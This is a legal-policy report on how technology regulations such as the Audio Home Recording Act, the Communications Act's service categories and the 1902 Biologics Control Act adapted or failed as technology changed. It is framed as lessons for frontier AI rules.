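# How laws have survived changes in the technology they regulate, and what frontier AI rules could borrow

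## What it takes for a law to outlive the technology it was written for

Every law that regulates a technology is based on assumptions about what the technology can do, who makes it and how people use it. Those assumptions eventually go out of date. Some laws become useless within a few years, while others keep working for decades, even as machines and medicines appear that their drafters never imagined. Legal scholars have tried to find out why. The question now has practical importance for governments because they have begun to write rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them), and those models change quickly.

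The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American copyright law, shows how technology can leave a law behind. Congress passed it in response to digital recorders, which reached consumers in the 1980s and could copy music over and over with almost no loss of quality. The Act let people keep copying music for private use, but it required makers of "digital audio recording devices" to pay a royalty, generally 2 percent of the wholesale price, and to build in a system that blocked copies of copies. Diamond Multimedia later released the Rio, a cassette-sized player that held about an hour of music as MP3 files, which are roughly a twelfth the size of the original audio. The record companies sued in 1998, and in June 1999 a federal appeals court found that the Act did not cover the Rio.

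*Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999) held that the Rio, a portable music player, fell outside the Audio Home Recording Act. The Act covered only devices that could copy a "digital musical recording", which Judge O'Scannlain read as a physical object holding only sounds and material incidental to them. The Rio copied music from a computer's hard drive, which did not qualify because it also holds word processors and databases. The Act did not cover computers either, since copying music is not their "primary purpose". The trial judge had warned that on this reading any manufacturer could avoid the Act by passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain allowed that this might be true, but thought the Act was "expressly designed to create this loophole".

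The Act is still in force. Under a notice summarised in PolicyRisk's *Copyright Office Keeps Music Royalty Collectives in Place*, makers of digital audio devices must pay their royalties through a government website from 30 April 2025. But the loophole has grown, because a later court relied on the Rio decision to rule that the Act does not cover hard-drive recorders in cars, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *I'm in love with my car and the digital audio recording device*.

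### Technological shift and survival

A technological shift is a change that undermines an assumption on which a law's categories, measures or duties rest, as opposed to steady improvement within those categories. The definitions in the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 rested on the assumption that people would copy music with machines made for the job, onto objects that held nothing else. Digital tape recorders that merely ran longer or cost less would still have fallen under those definitions. The MP3 file on a hard drive was a technological shift because it undermined that assumption.

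Most inventions cause no trouble for existing law. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, notes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) sorts the problems that new technology does cause into four kinds. New conduct may need a law of its own, people may not know how an existing law applies, a rule may catch too much or too little, or a rule may rest on "a premise that no longer exists". One invention can cause several of these problems at once. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother, so a rule giving custody to the "mother" was clear. Afterwards the word could mean either of two women, which nobody drafting such a rule in 1800 could have foreseen.

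In this report, a law survives a change in technology if it stays in force without wholesale replacement and still serves its purpose. The Audio Home Recording Act is still in force, but it does not serve its purpose, at least as a means of paying copyright owners for digital copying.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard argument against waiting for a technology to settle before writing the law. Early in a technology's life, when people could still control it, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains that a technology's effects appear only once firms have built it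 into products and people have arranged their lives around it, and by then its makers and users have a stake in keeping it.

Regulators have controlled some technological risks since 1980, which would have been hopeless if Collingridge's dilemma were literally true. Parson, an environmental lawyer, reviews several decades of risk control and finds that it worked best in a few situations. One is when a new technology has familiar risks. A novel engine still emits pollutants that chemists understand, so regulators could clean up cars, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Another is nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the worst case. Knowledge was poor, but control was strong because a few competent operators ran the plants and engineers could add several layers of safeguards. Parson concedes that a few decades may be too short a time to judge rare disasters.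 Regulators did worse when scientists discovered a new way of causing harm after the product was already in wide use, as with the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. He argues that they also struggle when the harm depends mostly on what people choose to do with a technology, or when one name covers a changing set of techniques. He put artificial intelligence in that last group.

Collingridge proposed remedies, which Genus and Stirling think the many people who cite him neglect. He wanted decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily reverse, keep several technical options open, and favour systems that tolerate mistakes. Applied to legislation, his advice is to worry less about getting the first version right and more about how hard it will be to correct.

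Correcting a law takes time, though, even when its flaws are known. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats law's lag behind technology as the classic pattern, and adds that firms may react to a rule by finding a way round it, so the conduct being regulated changes partly because of the law. When a federal appeals court ruled in the Microsoft antitrust case in 2001, the conduct it was judging was six years old, and the court remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

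Some scholars think legislators worry too much about law falling behind technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fear of new technology produces brittle special laws that protect incumbents, and that the common law, the body of general principles that judges develop case by case, can already handle most of the problems new technology raises. The Audio Home Recording Act, a brittle special law, partly supports this argument. But the common law can also become outdated. Nineteenth-century American courts made railway workers bear the risk of accidents, partly on the theory that workers were best placed to prevent them. Air brakes and automatic couplers removed whatever truth that theory had, yet Bennett Moses reports that only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in 1890 had train brakes. It took a statute, in 1893, to require the equipment and to deny railways without it the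 defence that workers bore the risk.

### Five ways to change a law without replacing it

There are five ways to adapt a law without replacing it: new interpretation, delegated rule-making, exceptions and waivers, piecemeal amendment, and expiry with renewal. They differ in speed and in who decides.

New interpretation means that judges or officials apply the old words, or an old judge-made rule, to a new thing. American courts once admitted a business record without its author's testimony only if it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. A computer file that staff update constantly has no original entry, so many courts loosened the rule and admitted printouts without new legislation. But this route works only if a dispute reaches a court and the judge is willing to put a rule's purpose ahead of its wording, which Judge O'Scannlain was unwilling to do. Regulators can also reinterpret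 statutes. For forty years, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended this practice, known as agency deference, in 2024.

With delegated rule-making, the legislature sets the aim and lets an executive body make or amend binding rules within limits. An agency with technical staff can usually replace an outdated rule faster than a legislature can. But in Bennett Moses's example, an agency with power over the safety of "vehicles" can do nothing about other means of travel. Legislators can also accidentally undo their own delegation. In 1990 Congress tied graduated duties for American states with smog to one particular ozone limit, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the duties no longer matched it,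 and years of litigation followed.

Exceptions and waivers keep a rule in place but lift it for certain cases. For example, railways often held rights of way over land far from any they owned, and the general law did not let them transfer such rights. Courts made an exception for commercial rights of this kind. A regulator can similarly waive a rule for a single firm or a trial period. Exceptions and waivers are easy to make and reverse, but with enough of them, people can no longer tell what the rule requires.

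Legislatures usually update a law by rewriting the provision that has failed and keeping the rest. This can be very slow. A California provision of 1872 conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. Litigants were using blood tests in paternity cases from the 1930s, but California did not let such tests defeat the presumption until 1980.

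A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which forces legislators to review the law and gives them a chance to revise it. Congress handles farm legislation this way, roughly every five years. But a good law can lapse if legislators can't agree on its successor.

### Rules and standards

How often a law needs any of this depends partly on how specific it is. Lawyers distinguish prescriptive rules, which state in detail what people must do or what the law covers, from principles-based rules, or standards, which state an objective and leave the means to the regulator or the regulated firm. In practice there are levels of specificity between the two, which Bennett Moses illustrates with the example of car brakes.

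A vehicle safety law can be written at several levels of generality. The most specific version would require every vehicle to have anti-lock brakes, which is clear but rules out any better brake. A more general version would require every vehicle to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a road with a given depth of water. That wording is technology-neutral, meaning that it specifies a function or effect rather than a technique, and it treats all existing brakes alike. But a car with poor brakes would fail the test even if it bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. A still more general law could require tests showing that a car will not collide harmfully with a stationary object that comes into the driver's view. The most general version would require everyone to act so as to preserve human life. New inventions would never make that duty obsolete, but it is so general that no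 car company would change a design because of it.

Her advice is to make a law as general as it can be while still having a practical effect. But the right level of generality depends on the technology of the day. When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, engineers could prevent interference only by putting stations on different frequencies, so an effective law had to regulate frequencies. Techniques dating from the 1940s let transmitters share a frequency. The drafters of 1927 had not made a mistake, because a vaguer law would have left listeners with noise.

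Moving up the ladder also reduces legal certainty, the ability to know in advance what the law requires. A firm can check a stopping distance with a tape measure, but whether its car is "reasonably safe" may stay open until a regulator or court decides. A prescriptive rule gives certainty until the technology shifts and then can fail all at once, as in 1999, whereas a standard always leaves everyone in a little doubt. Careful drafting reduces doubt only about cases the drafter can picture. A drafter can specify whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers roller skates, but *Legal Evolution in Response to Technological Change* finds that the disputes a new technology brings are often unforeseeable.

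### Four tests of survival

"Still serves its purpose" is too loose to compare a telephone statute with an export control. Four questions make it more definite.

1. Did the law reach the new technology where it should have? Errors run in both directions. The park's ban on vehicles, to stay with Bennett Moses's examples, would stop a silent car that could hurt nobody and miss a noisy one that flew overhead.

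2. Did its purpose hold? A law can apply exactly as written and still fail here. Some American states, to protect cattle drovers, let farmers claim for trampled crops only if they had put up a proper fence. Then barbed wire made it cheap to fence large tracts, and laws meant to keep the range open no longer did so. Purpose can also be a matter of dispute. Bennett Moses takes the 1992 Act to be about compensating copyright owners, and on that view it failed. O'Scannlain, quoting a Senate report, took its main purpose to be protecting private copying, and on that view the Rio was exactly what Congress had wanted.

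3. How long did the adjustment take, and at what cost? California took about half a century over blood tests. Costs include litigation and the harm done while everyone waits, and also something harder to count, the products that nobody developed because an old rule stood in the way.

4. Who decided, and to whom did they answer? Legislators face voters; judges and agency staff mostly do not. Parson argues that, where knowledge is thin, expert bodies need more authority to tighten, loosen and redirect controls, including some say over what the law covers. He accepts that this moves power away from elected bodies and raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A law could do well on the other three tests because officials quietly rewrote it, and some people would call that a failure.

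The answers will often conflict. Quick adjustment and accountable adjustment, in particular, tend to pull against each other.

### The trouble with studying only survivors

Laws that failed may have had the same features as laws that lasted, so a list of what the lasting laws have in common could be a misleading basis for recommendations. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) met a version of this problem in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*. They were looking for American programmes that practised planned adaptation, meaning a prior commitment to re-examine a rule and a systematic effort to produce the evidence for doing so. They began with 32 federal initiatives that supposedly revised old rules, and only five qualified. Six of the rejected initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of those promises had been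 kept. Someone who saw only the five could therefore overestimate how reliably a promise of review leads to one.

Failures therefore need the same scrutiny as successes, and so do laws that officials kept alive only with great effort. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 used some open, functional wording. Its definition of a recording device began with "any machine or device", and manufacturers could replace the official copy-control system with any other that had "the same functional characteristics". Similar wording appears in laws that lasted, and it is easy to credit it for their survival. In the 1992 Act it made no difference, because another definition, two steps down the chain of definitions, covered only objects that held "only sounds".

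## Sorting services by function: American telephone law and the internet

The Audio Home Recording Act failed because one of its definitions fitted only one kind of recording. The Communications Act of 1934, which Congress wrote for telephones and radio, has done better. It still governs American communications, and for decades it worked for computer services because regulators sorted services by function, asking whether each one only carried a customer's information or also did something to it. The same sorting later led to a dispute over broadband that lasted more than twenty years.

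### The duties of a common carrier

Title II of the 1934 Act treats telephone companies as common carriers, which must serve anyone who reasonably asks. Their prices and practices must be "just and reasonable", and they may not discriminate unfairly between customers. Each carrier sets out its prices and conditions in a tariff, a public document that works as its contract with customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which the Act created, can reject a tariff that breaks these standards. In the 1960s most Americans had only one telephone company available, usually part of AT&T's Bell System, so these duties served as a substitute for competition.

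Nobody regulated computers this way. Early users had to travel to the machine and did not use the telephone network. In the 1960s, telephone lines began to let customers share a distant mainframe. Stockbrokers looked up prices, airlines handled reservations, and banks rented out computer time they were not using. It was unclear whether a firm that offered computing over telephone lines had become a common carrier, and whether telephone companies could sell computing themselves. The FCC opened an inquiry in 1966 and received so many thousands of pages of comments that it hired the Stanford Research Institute to summarise them, according to *The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"* (Blevins, 2016), a law professor's history of these years.

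### Computer I: data processing and communications

The inquiry, later called Computer I, ended in 1971 with the FCC separating data processing from communications. Data processing meant using a computer to store, retrieve, sort, merge or calculate data, and the FCC left it unregulated. Communications meant carrying messages, even if a computer did the routing, and it stayed under Title II. The FCC would examine "hybrid" services, which did some of both, one at a time to decide which was the primary use.

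The FCC also let telephone companies into data processing, on a condition it called maximum separation. A carrier with revenue above $1 million had to run its computer business through a subsidiary with its own equipment, accounts, directors and officers. Competitors feared that a telephone company could otherwise sell computing below cost and recover the loss from telephone customers who had no other provider. The rule made no difference to AT&T, the largest carrier, because it had agreed in a 1956 settlement with the Justice Department to sell only communications services.

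The hybrid category was the weak point of the 1971 decision, which assumed that processing happened in a big central machine and communications happened in the line leading to it. Intel introduced its first microprocessor that year. Within a few years, a terminal on an office desk could process data as well as send it, and telephone companies were putting computers into their own networks. Hybrids, which the FCC had treated as a special case, were becoming normal.

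Message switching, an early relative of email, was hard to classify. A computer received a message, stored it and sent it on later. Storing looked like data processing and sending looked like communications, so a provider could not be sure of its category until the FCC had studied its service. If the FCC classified the service as communications, the provider needed the agency's permission to enter the market and took on the duties of a telephone company. The test also depended on how customers used a service, so its category could change even if the provider altered nothing. The FCC applied the test in only two cases during the 1970s, both against carriers it already regulated. The damage seems to have come from uncertainty rather than enforcement, and one commenter told the FCC in 1977 that the uncertainty had held back computer messaging.

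### Computer II: basic and enhanced services

The FCC started again in 1976. It first proposed three categories (basic voice, basic non-voice and enhanced non-voice), plus a separate test for terminals, and later admitted that commenters had criticised every element of the scheme. Its final decision, in 1980, had only two categories.

A basic service offered only transmission, delivering the customer's information unchanged. An enhanced service ran over the telephone network but offered more than transmission. Under the FCC's rule, reproduced in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999), a service was enhanced if it used computer processing to act on the format, content or code of the customer's information, supplied new or restructured information, or let the customer interact with stored information. The FCC regulated basic services under Title II and left all enhanced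 services unregulated.

This test was easier to apply because nobody had to weigh one function against another. Anything beyond transmission made a service enhanced, so a firm could usually classify its own product without asking the regulator. A telephone call was basic, while voicemail was enhanced. Message switching, which had been hard to classify in 1971, was now easy to classify.

Under a test this broad, a telephone company could have escaped Title II by adding a trivial feature to each line and calling the whole service enhanced. The FCC prevented this through unbundling, which required a carrier that owned lines and sold enhanced services over them to sell the bare transmission too, on the same published terms its own enhanced business received. The categories therefore applied to parts of a carrier's product as well as to whole products, and independent computer firms could always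 buy the regulated part. AT&T also had to keep its enhanced services in a separate company, a condition the FCC dropped for everyone else. The FCC stopped regulating telephones, modems and other equipment on the customer's premises altogether.

### Computer III and the price of a phone call

Separate companies were expensive to run, and the FCC came to think it could prevent unfair competition without them. In Computer III (1986), it let the Bell companies, the regional telephone companies that had once belonged to AT&T, offer enhanced services from inside the regulated business if they accepted safeguards. A Bell company that wanted to sell an enhanced service had to publish a plan that covered nine points, including installation, repair and resale, and showed that rivals would get equally good connections. It also had to let rivals buy elements of its network separately. Further rules covered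 accounting, customers' private data and advance notice of network changes.

This was much harder to maintain than the two categories were. A federal appeals court threw out the rules on breaking up the network, and the FCC kept the companies to their existing plans while it tried again. Cannon, an FCC lawyer, needed a long list of definitions to explain the rules in force around 2001 in the guide *Where Internet Service Providers and Telephone Companies Compete*. By then the proceedings had been running for more than thirty years, and a Bell company could choose between the separate company of Computer II and the safeguards of Computer III.

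A 1983 FCC decision outside the Inquiries had a more visible effect. Long-distance companies paid local telephone companies a charge for every minute of a call, at both ends. Enhanced service providers also used local networks to carry traffic between states, but the FCC decided that they did not owe this charge. They were not carriers, so it treated them as ordinary business customers who paid a flat monthly rate for their lines.

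The exemption became important a decade later, when internet service providers began selling access by dial-up modem. Providers could rent business lines at a flat rate, customers could reach them with unmetered local calls, and a subscription with unlimited use could be sold for about $20 a month. Oxman contrasts this with Britain, where customers paid for calls by the minute. He reports that American internet providers took in more than $15 billion in 1998, against $4 billion for providers in all of Europe. Oxman was an FCC lawyer praising FCC policy, and America's flat-rate local calls were older than the exemption. Still, a per-minute charge on providers would have made flat-rate internet access hard to sell.

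### How much credit the Inquiries deserve

Many lawyers credit the Computer Inquiries with making the internet possible. Blevins quotes Cannon calling them "a necessary precondition" for its success, and Oxman describes the effect of leaving data processing unregulated as "nothing short of explosive". But Blevins went through the FCC's archives and concluded that a series of less famous decisions had already opened the telephone network to computers, and that the Inquiries mostly ratified the result.

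The computer firms that wrote to the FCC in the 1960s complained mainly about prices and restrictions. A data call lasting a few seconds cost as much as three minutes of talk. Leased lines came in speeds of 2,000 or 50,000 bits per second, with nothing in between. AT&T's tariffs prevented customers from attaching their own modems to the public network and restricted sharing leased lines with other firms or reselling spare capacity. In Computer I, the FCC left these complaints to other proceedings, which are the ones Blevins has in mind.

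In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on the Carterfone, a device that linked a telephone to a two-way radio so that people on ranches and oil fields could take calls. In 1969 it let a small company called MCI compete with AT&T on private lines between St. Louis and Chicago, and in 1971 it opened that business to other newcomers. In 1976 it ordered carriers to allow sharing and resale. But after the Carterfone ruling AT&T required customers to rent a protective device before they could plug in their own equipment, and the FCC needed years of further proceedings, including court fights with state regulators, to establish the right to connect. By 1979, a year before Computer II, a trade association described hundreds of companies making modems, terminals and similar equipment.

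On this account, the Inquiries themselves changed little. No regulator had ever treated data processing as a telephone service, AT&T was already out of the data processing market, and the telephone company GTE had voluntarily separated its data business in 1967. Blevins does credit Computer I with an effect that its admirers overlook. The comments it collected were the first to document how badly the telephone network served computers. MCI asked the FCC in 1968 to treat those comments as evidence of demand for its service, and the FCC relied on them when it opened the market for such services in 1971.

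Blevins is convincing about the 1960s and 1970s, since a rule from 1980 cannot explain growth that came before it. His case is weaker for the 1990s, when dial-up providers depended on the exemption from per-minute charges, which they had only because they were not carriers. He accepts that the Inquiries may have reinforced later growth, but replies that the break-up of AT&T came at about the same time as the Computer II rules, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Most likely, the categories kept telephone regulation away from internet firms, while enforcement of Title II opened the lines those firms needed. The words "just and reasonable" had been in the Act since 1934, but carriers discriminated under them for decades until the FCC decided to apply them differently.

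### What Congress changed in 1996

Until 1996, the line between basic and enhanced services existed only in the FCC's rules. When the 1971 version failed, the FCC replaced it within nine years. Congress put a similar line into the statute with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which amended the 1934 Act and ended the legal monopoly of local telephone companies.

The 1996 Act defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. A "telecommunications service" is the offering of this to the public for a fee. An "information service" is the offering of a capability for acquiring, storing, transforming, retrieving or otherwise handling information by means of telecommunications. The definition excludes capabilities that a company uses only to manage its own telecommunications network. The FCC told Congress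 in 1998 that the new categories appeared to cover the same services as the old pair, and that the two new categories did not overlap. But the FCC could no longer rewrite the categories if a technological shift undermined them; it could only reinterpret them.

Congress did give the FCC a new way to relax the consequences of a label. The agency had tried this before without clear authority. In 1976 it had kept resellers of telephone capacity under Title II while waiving the most burdensome duties, but in 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not simply excuse long-distance companies from filing tariffs. The 1996 Act supplied the missing power, called forbearance. The FCC must stop applying a provision of the Act or one of its own rules to a telecommunications carrier or service if it finds that

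- it does not need the provision to keep charges and practices just, reasonable and free of unfair discrimination,
- it does not need the provision to protect consumers, and
- dropping it is consistent with the public interest.

Carriers can petition for forbearance, and a petition succeeds automatically unless the FCC denies it within a year, or fifteen months with an extension. In 2006 the four sitting commissioners split evenly over Verizon's petition on business broadband. Verizon won because the deadline passed, and an appeals court later held that there was no agency decision for it to review. This is a poor result on the test of who decided and to whom they answered.

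The 1996 Act also requires the FCC to re-examine its rules for telecommunications providers in every even-numbered year and to repeal or modify any that competition has made unnecessary. The FCC took the view that a rule need not be indispensable to count as "necessary," and an appeals court accepted that reading in 2004. Forbearance and biennial review both allow the FCC to remove duties as competition grows, but they do not help it when a service it has left unregulated begins to look like a monopoly.

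### Cable broadband: transmission or processing?

Dial-up internet access had fit the categories well because customers usually bought it from two companies. The telephone company sold the line, which was transmission, and the internet provider sold everything else. Cable television companies began selling broadband in the late 1990s, with both parts included in one price.

Suppose a cable customer types a website's name into a browser. The computer asks the cable company's server for the matching numerical address, which looks like processing because the server retrieves stored information. The request for the page then travels along the cable to the company's equipment and out to the internet, which is transmission. If the company keeps copies of popular pages, its server may send one back, which is storage. Otherwise the page comes from the distant website and passes through the cable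 network unchanged, which is also transmission. The company may also provide an email account and space for a personal web page, both of which are processing and storage.

Both kinds of activity take place, so the dispute is about what the company "offers". If it offers one inseparable product that includes processing, the product is an information service. If it offers a connection with extras attached, the connection is a telecommunications service. Address lookup and page copying may not count as extras, because the statute's exception for network management arguably covers them.

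The classification matters a great deal because the Act has no middle category. The provider of a telecommunications service is a common carrier, with every Title II duty that the FCC has not lifted, but the FCC has very little power over an information service. In 2010 it tried to get round this by adopting net neutrality rules while still classifying broadband as an information service. Such rules generally stop broadband companies from blocking lawful websites and applications or discriminating between them. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down the main rules because they imposed common-carrier duties on companies that the FCC had said were not common carriers. The court left in place a duty to disclose how companies manage their networks. Classification matters less in European Union telecoms law, which attaches its heaviest duties to companies with market power.

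### Reclassification from 2002 to 2025

At first the FCC treated cable broadband and broadband over telephone lines differently, although they did the same job. In 1998 it ruled that broadband over telephone lines was a telecommunications service. Early in 1999 it declined to regulate cable broadband, hoping the young market would grow faster unregulated. It classified cable broadband as an information service in 2002 and did the same for broadband over telephone lines in 2005. It then changed the classification of broadband three times.

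| FCC order | Label for broadband | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it, 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | D.C. Circuit upheld the label, 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit struck it down, 2025 |

The courts could approve opposite answers because of *Chevron* deference, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. A court first asked whether the statute settled the question. If it did not, the court accepted the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have chosen another.

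In *NCTA v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005), the Supreme Court considered whether cable companies that sell broadband "offer" a telecommunications service. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, found the word ambiguous. He reasoned that a car dealer offers cars, but people would not normally say that the dealer also offers engines and chassis. Justice Scalia dissented, joined in part by two other justices. He thought a pizzeria that delivers could hardly deny that it offers delivery. The Court deferred to the FCC's view that the cable companies did not offer a telecommunications service, and added that the agency could later change its position if it gave adequate reasons and its new reading was reasonable.

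The FCC took up that invitation in 2015. It argued that customers now bought broadband mainly to reach other companies' services, and it classed broadband as telecommunications. It also used forbearance heavily, keeping the rules against blocking and discrimination but declining to regulate prices in advance or make companies open their lines to rivals. Forbearance thus partly made up for the missing middle category. After the change of president in 2017 the FCC reversed itself, and in April 2024, under another president, it restored the 2015 approach. Companies had to plan around a rule that depended on elections, and the reversals reflected politics more than adaptation, since the technology had changed little between 2015 and 2024.

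In June 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, rather than defer to an agency's interpretation under *Chevron*. The Court found that *Chevron* deference violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how courts review agencies, but said that earlier decisions upholding specific agency actions still stood.

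On 2 January 2025, in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Ohio, ruled that broadband is an information service and struck down the FCC's 2024 order. *No More Deference* (2025), an analysis by Congress's own research staff at the Congressional Research Service, explains that the reasoning depended on the words "offering a capability". The court held that a broadband company plainly lets its customers retrieve and use information, and that the information can belong to someone else. This reading is hard to limit to broadband, since an ordinary telephone line also lets a caller reach recorded information that belongs to someone else. The companies had argued that *Brand X* bound the court, but the judges disagreed because *Brand X* had upheld a different order. By the same logic, an agency that issues a new rule cannot rely on an earlier court decision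 that found the theory behind it reasonable.

The ruling has held. The full Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the case in March 2025, and no judge asked for a vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Denies Rehearing in Net Neutrality Challenge* (2025). The groups defending the order then let the deadline for a Supreme Court appeal pass, and Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025) announced that they would look to state and other federal remedies.

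Companies now have a more stable answer than the FCC gave them in two decades, but the FCC can no longer adjust the classification if the market changes. Congress can, and members have introduced bills in both directions for years, but none has passed. The ruling has also moved some of the dispute to the states. Appeals courts have held that the FCC cannot override state broadband laws where it lacks the power to regulate, so companies freed from federal duties can still face state ones. California, Washington and New York have net neutrality measures, and New York also passed a law in 2021 limiting what companies may charge poorer households for broadband. The industry is still contesting the states' power. Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reports a cable group's argument that the FCC can stop states from regulating broadband prices.

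### The shrinking base for universal service

The information service label also adds to telephone bills. One purpose of the 1934 Act is universal service, meaning that everyone should be able to get communications services. AT&T once paid for this by overcharging on profitable routes and undercharging for local service. The 1996 Act replaced these hidden subsidies with an explicit fund, to which every interstate telecommunications carrier must contribute. The fund spends about $8 billion a year on rural networks, poorer households, schools, libraries and rural health care. Much of this now pays for internet access.

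Carriers pay the Universal Service Fund a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international telecommunications, and usually pass the charge on to customers. The FCC sets the percentage each quarter by dividing the fund's expected costs by the carriers' expected revenue, with some adjustments. Broadband revenue does not count, because broadband is an information service. As people moved from telephone calls to the internet, the revenue that does count fell. It went from about $75 billion in 2003 to $32.3 billion in 2025, according to Billy Jack Gregg, a retired consumer advocate who has tracked the figures since 2003 (Broadband Breakfast, *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected to Reach Record 42.3%*, 2026).

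The fund paid out $8.45 billion in 2025, which is about 11 percent of the 2003 revenue but about 26 percent of the 2025 revenue. The official percentage is higher than this ratio, partly because carriers do not contribute on the revenue they collect through the surcharge itself. The official percentage was below 6 in 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (2026) gives 17.9 percent for the second quarter of 2016 and 37.0 percent for the same quarter of 2026, though annual spending stayed fairly level over that decade. It is 42.0 percent for the last quarter of 2026, according to *Announcements* (2026) from USAC, the company that runs the fund. People who still pay for long-distance calls therefore pay a steeply rising surcharge, partly to fund other people's broadband, while broadband customers pay no surcharge on their internet service.

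Broadband's legal classification is not the only reason its revenue stays out of the Universal Service Fund. When the FCC classed broadband as telecommunications in 2015, it used forbearance to keep that revenue out, and in 2024 its chair warned a senator that including it would raise broadband bills. The statute also lets the FCC require contributions from any other provider of interstate telecommunications if the public interest calls for it. In 2006 the FCC used this power on companies that carry telephone calls over the internet. An appeals court largely upheld the decision the next year, accepting that transmission was a component of what those companies sold.

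The same argument might work for broadband, but the appeals court had relied on deference to the agency, so it is unclear whether the argument would succeed today. The Supreme Court upheld the fund's basic structure in 2025, in a case about delegated power, without settling who else should pay. Telephone companies want the FCC to charge large online businesses as well, and argue that these businesses earn money over networks that others build. The online businesses reply that they already invest in networks and are outside the FCC's authority. A bill in the current Congress would require contributions from both broadband companies and online businesses.

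## Open-ended definitions and product licensing: drug law and biologics

The Telecommunications Act puts a service in one of two categories, and most of what the regulator can do depends on which one. American law on biological medicines instead has a vague list of covered products, and nobody may sell a product on the list until a government agency has licensed it. Congress wrote the list in 1902 for vaccines and horse serum. With a few additions, it now covers treatments that edit a patient's genes.

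### What makes a medicine a biologic

Aspirin and most other common drugs are small molecules that chemists make through a fixed series of reactions. Another laboratory can identify the molecule in a tablet and make an exact copy. Biologics come from living things and include vaccines, blood products, antibodies, many proteins and living cells. They are usually much larger (an antibody is about 800 times as heavy as an aspirin molecule) and harder to describe completely. Batches differ slightly because living cells make them, and a manufacturer that changes how it grows the cells may change the product. Regulators therefore pay close attention to the factory and its methods.

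Scientists do not agree on exactly which products count as biologics. Korwek (2007), in *What Are Biologics?*, traces the legal definition through a century of statutes and regulations. He finds that some people define biologics by their source, others by their size or how they act in the body, and that the legal terms come from the early history of immunisation.

### The 1901 deaths and the 1902 Act

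In 1901 the two most important biologics were smallpox vaccine and diphtheria antitoxin. To make antitoxin, producers injected a horse with rising doses of diphtheria toxin over weeks or months. Once its blood held enough antitoxin, they bled the horse, let the blood clot and bottled the clear serum. At the St. Louis health department, a part-time bacteriologist and a janitor did this work. One of the department's horses, Jim, developed tetanus a few days after a bleeding. The staff distributed the serum from that bleeding anyway, untested and labelled with the date of an earlier one, and thirteen children died.

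That autumn about eighty people in Camden, New Jersey, developed tetanus after smallpox vaccination, and eleven of them died. Nearly all the vaccine came from one company, though nobody proved that the vaccine was contaminated. Parents in Chicago began refusing antitoxin, and diphtheria deaths there rose by a third in November.

The large manufacturers wanted federal regulation. Some health departments already made their own vaccines and antitoxins, and the deaths might have led more to do so, which could have destroyed the commercial business. A federal licence would reassure the public, and strict standards might drive out small competitors. Congress was generally hostile to regulating business at the time, but it passed the bill in under three months without a hearing, a floor debate or a recorded vote.

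The Biologics Control Act of 1902 banned interstate sales of any "virus, therapeutic serum, toxin, antitoxin, or analogous product" for human disease unless it came from a licensed establishment. The drafters based the list on French and Italian laws. Officials could inspect factories and suspend or revoke licences, and labels had to carry a licence number and an expiry date. The Act left most other questions open. The Hygienic Laboratory, a small unit of what became the Public Health Service, carried out the inspections and tests. It later became the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which did this work until 1972, according to FDA's *The History of Biologics Regulation*.

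### How officials read "analogous product"

The Act did not clearly allow officials to refuse a licence because a product did not work. Buyers could easily mistake the licence number on the label for a government endorsement, and thousands of remedies with false claims were on sale, so officials decided to license as few kinds of product as they could.

The first test came in 1903, when a company applied to license a "serum" made from urea and mercury, which it advertised as a cure for blood poisoning. Officials refused, saying the company had bought the ingredients from others. In 1907 they declined to license a thyroid remedy made from sheep serum because patients swallowed it, although the Act did not exclude oral products. From 1909 they also excluded extracts of animal glands from licensing. According to an internal note, few of these extracts worked, and licensing them would make them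 respectable.

Officials could have defined "analogous product" by function. Britain did something like this in 1925, when Parliament let regulators license treatments whose purity or potency could not be adequately measured by chemical tests. The Public Health Service never adopted a functional definition. It excluded catgut sutures even though they could carry tetanus, the same hazard that had led to the 1902 Act.

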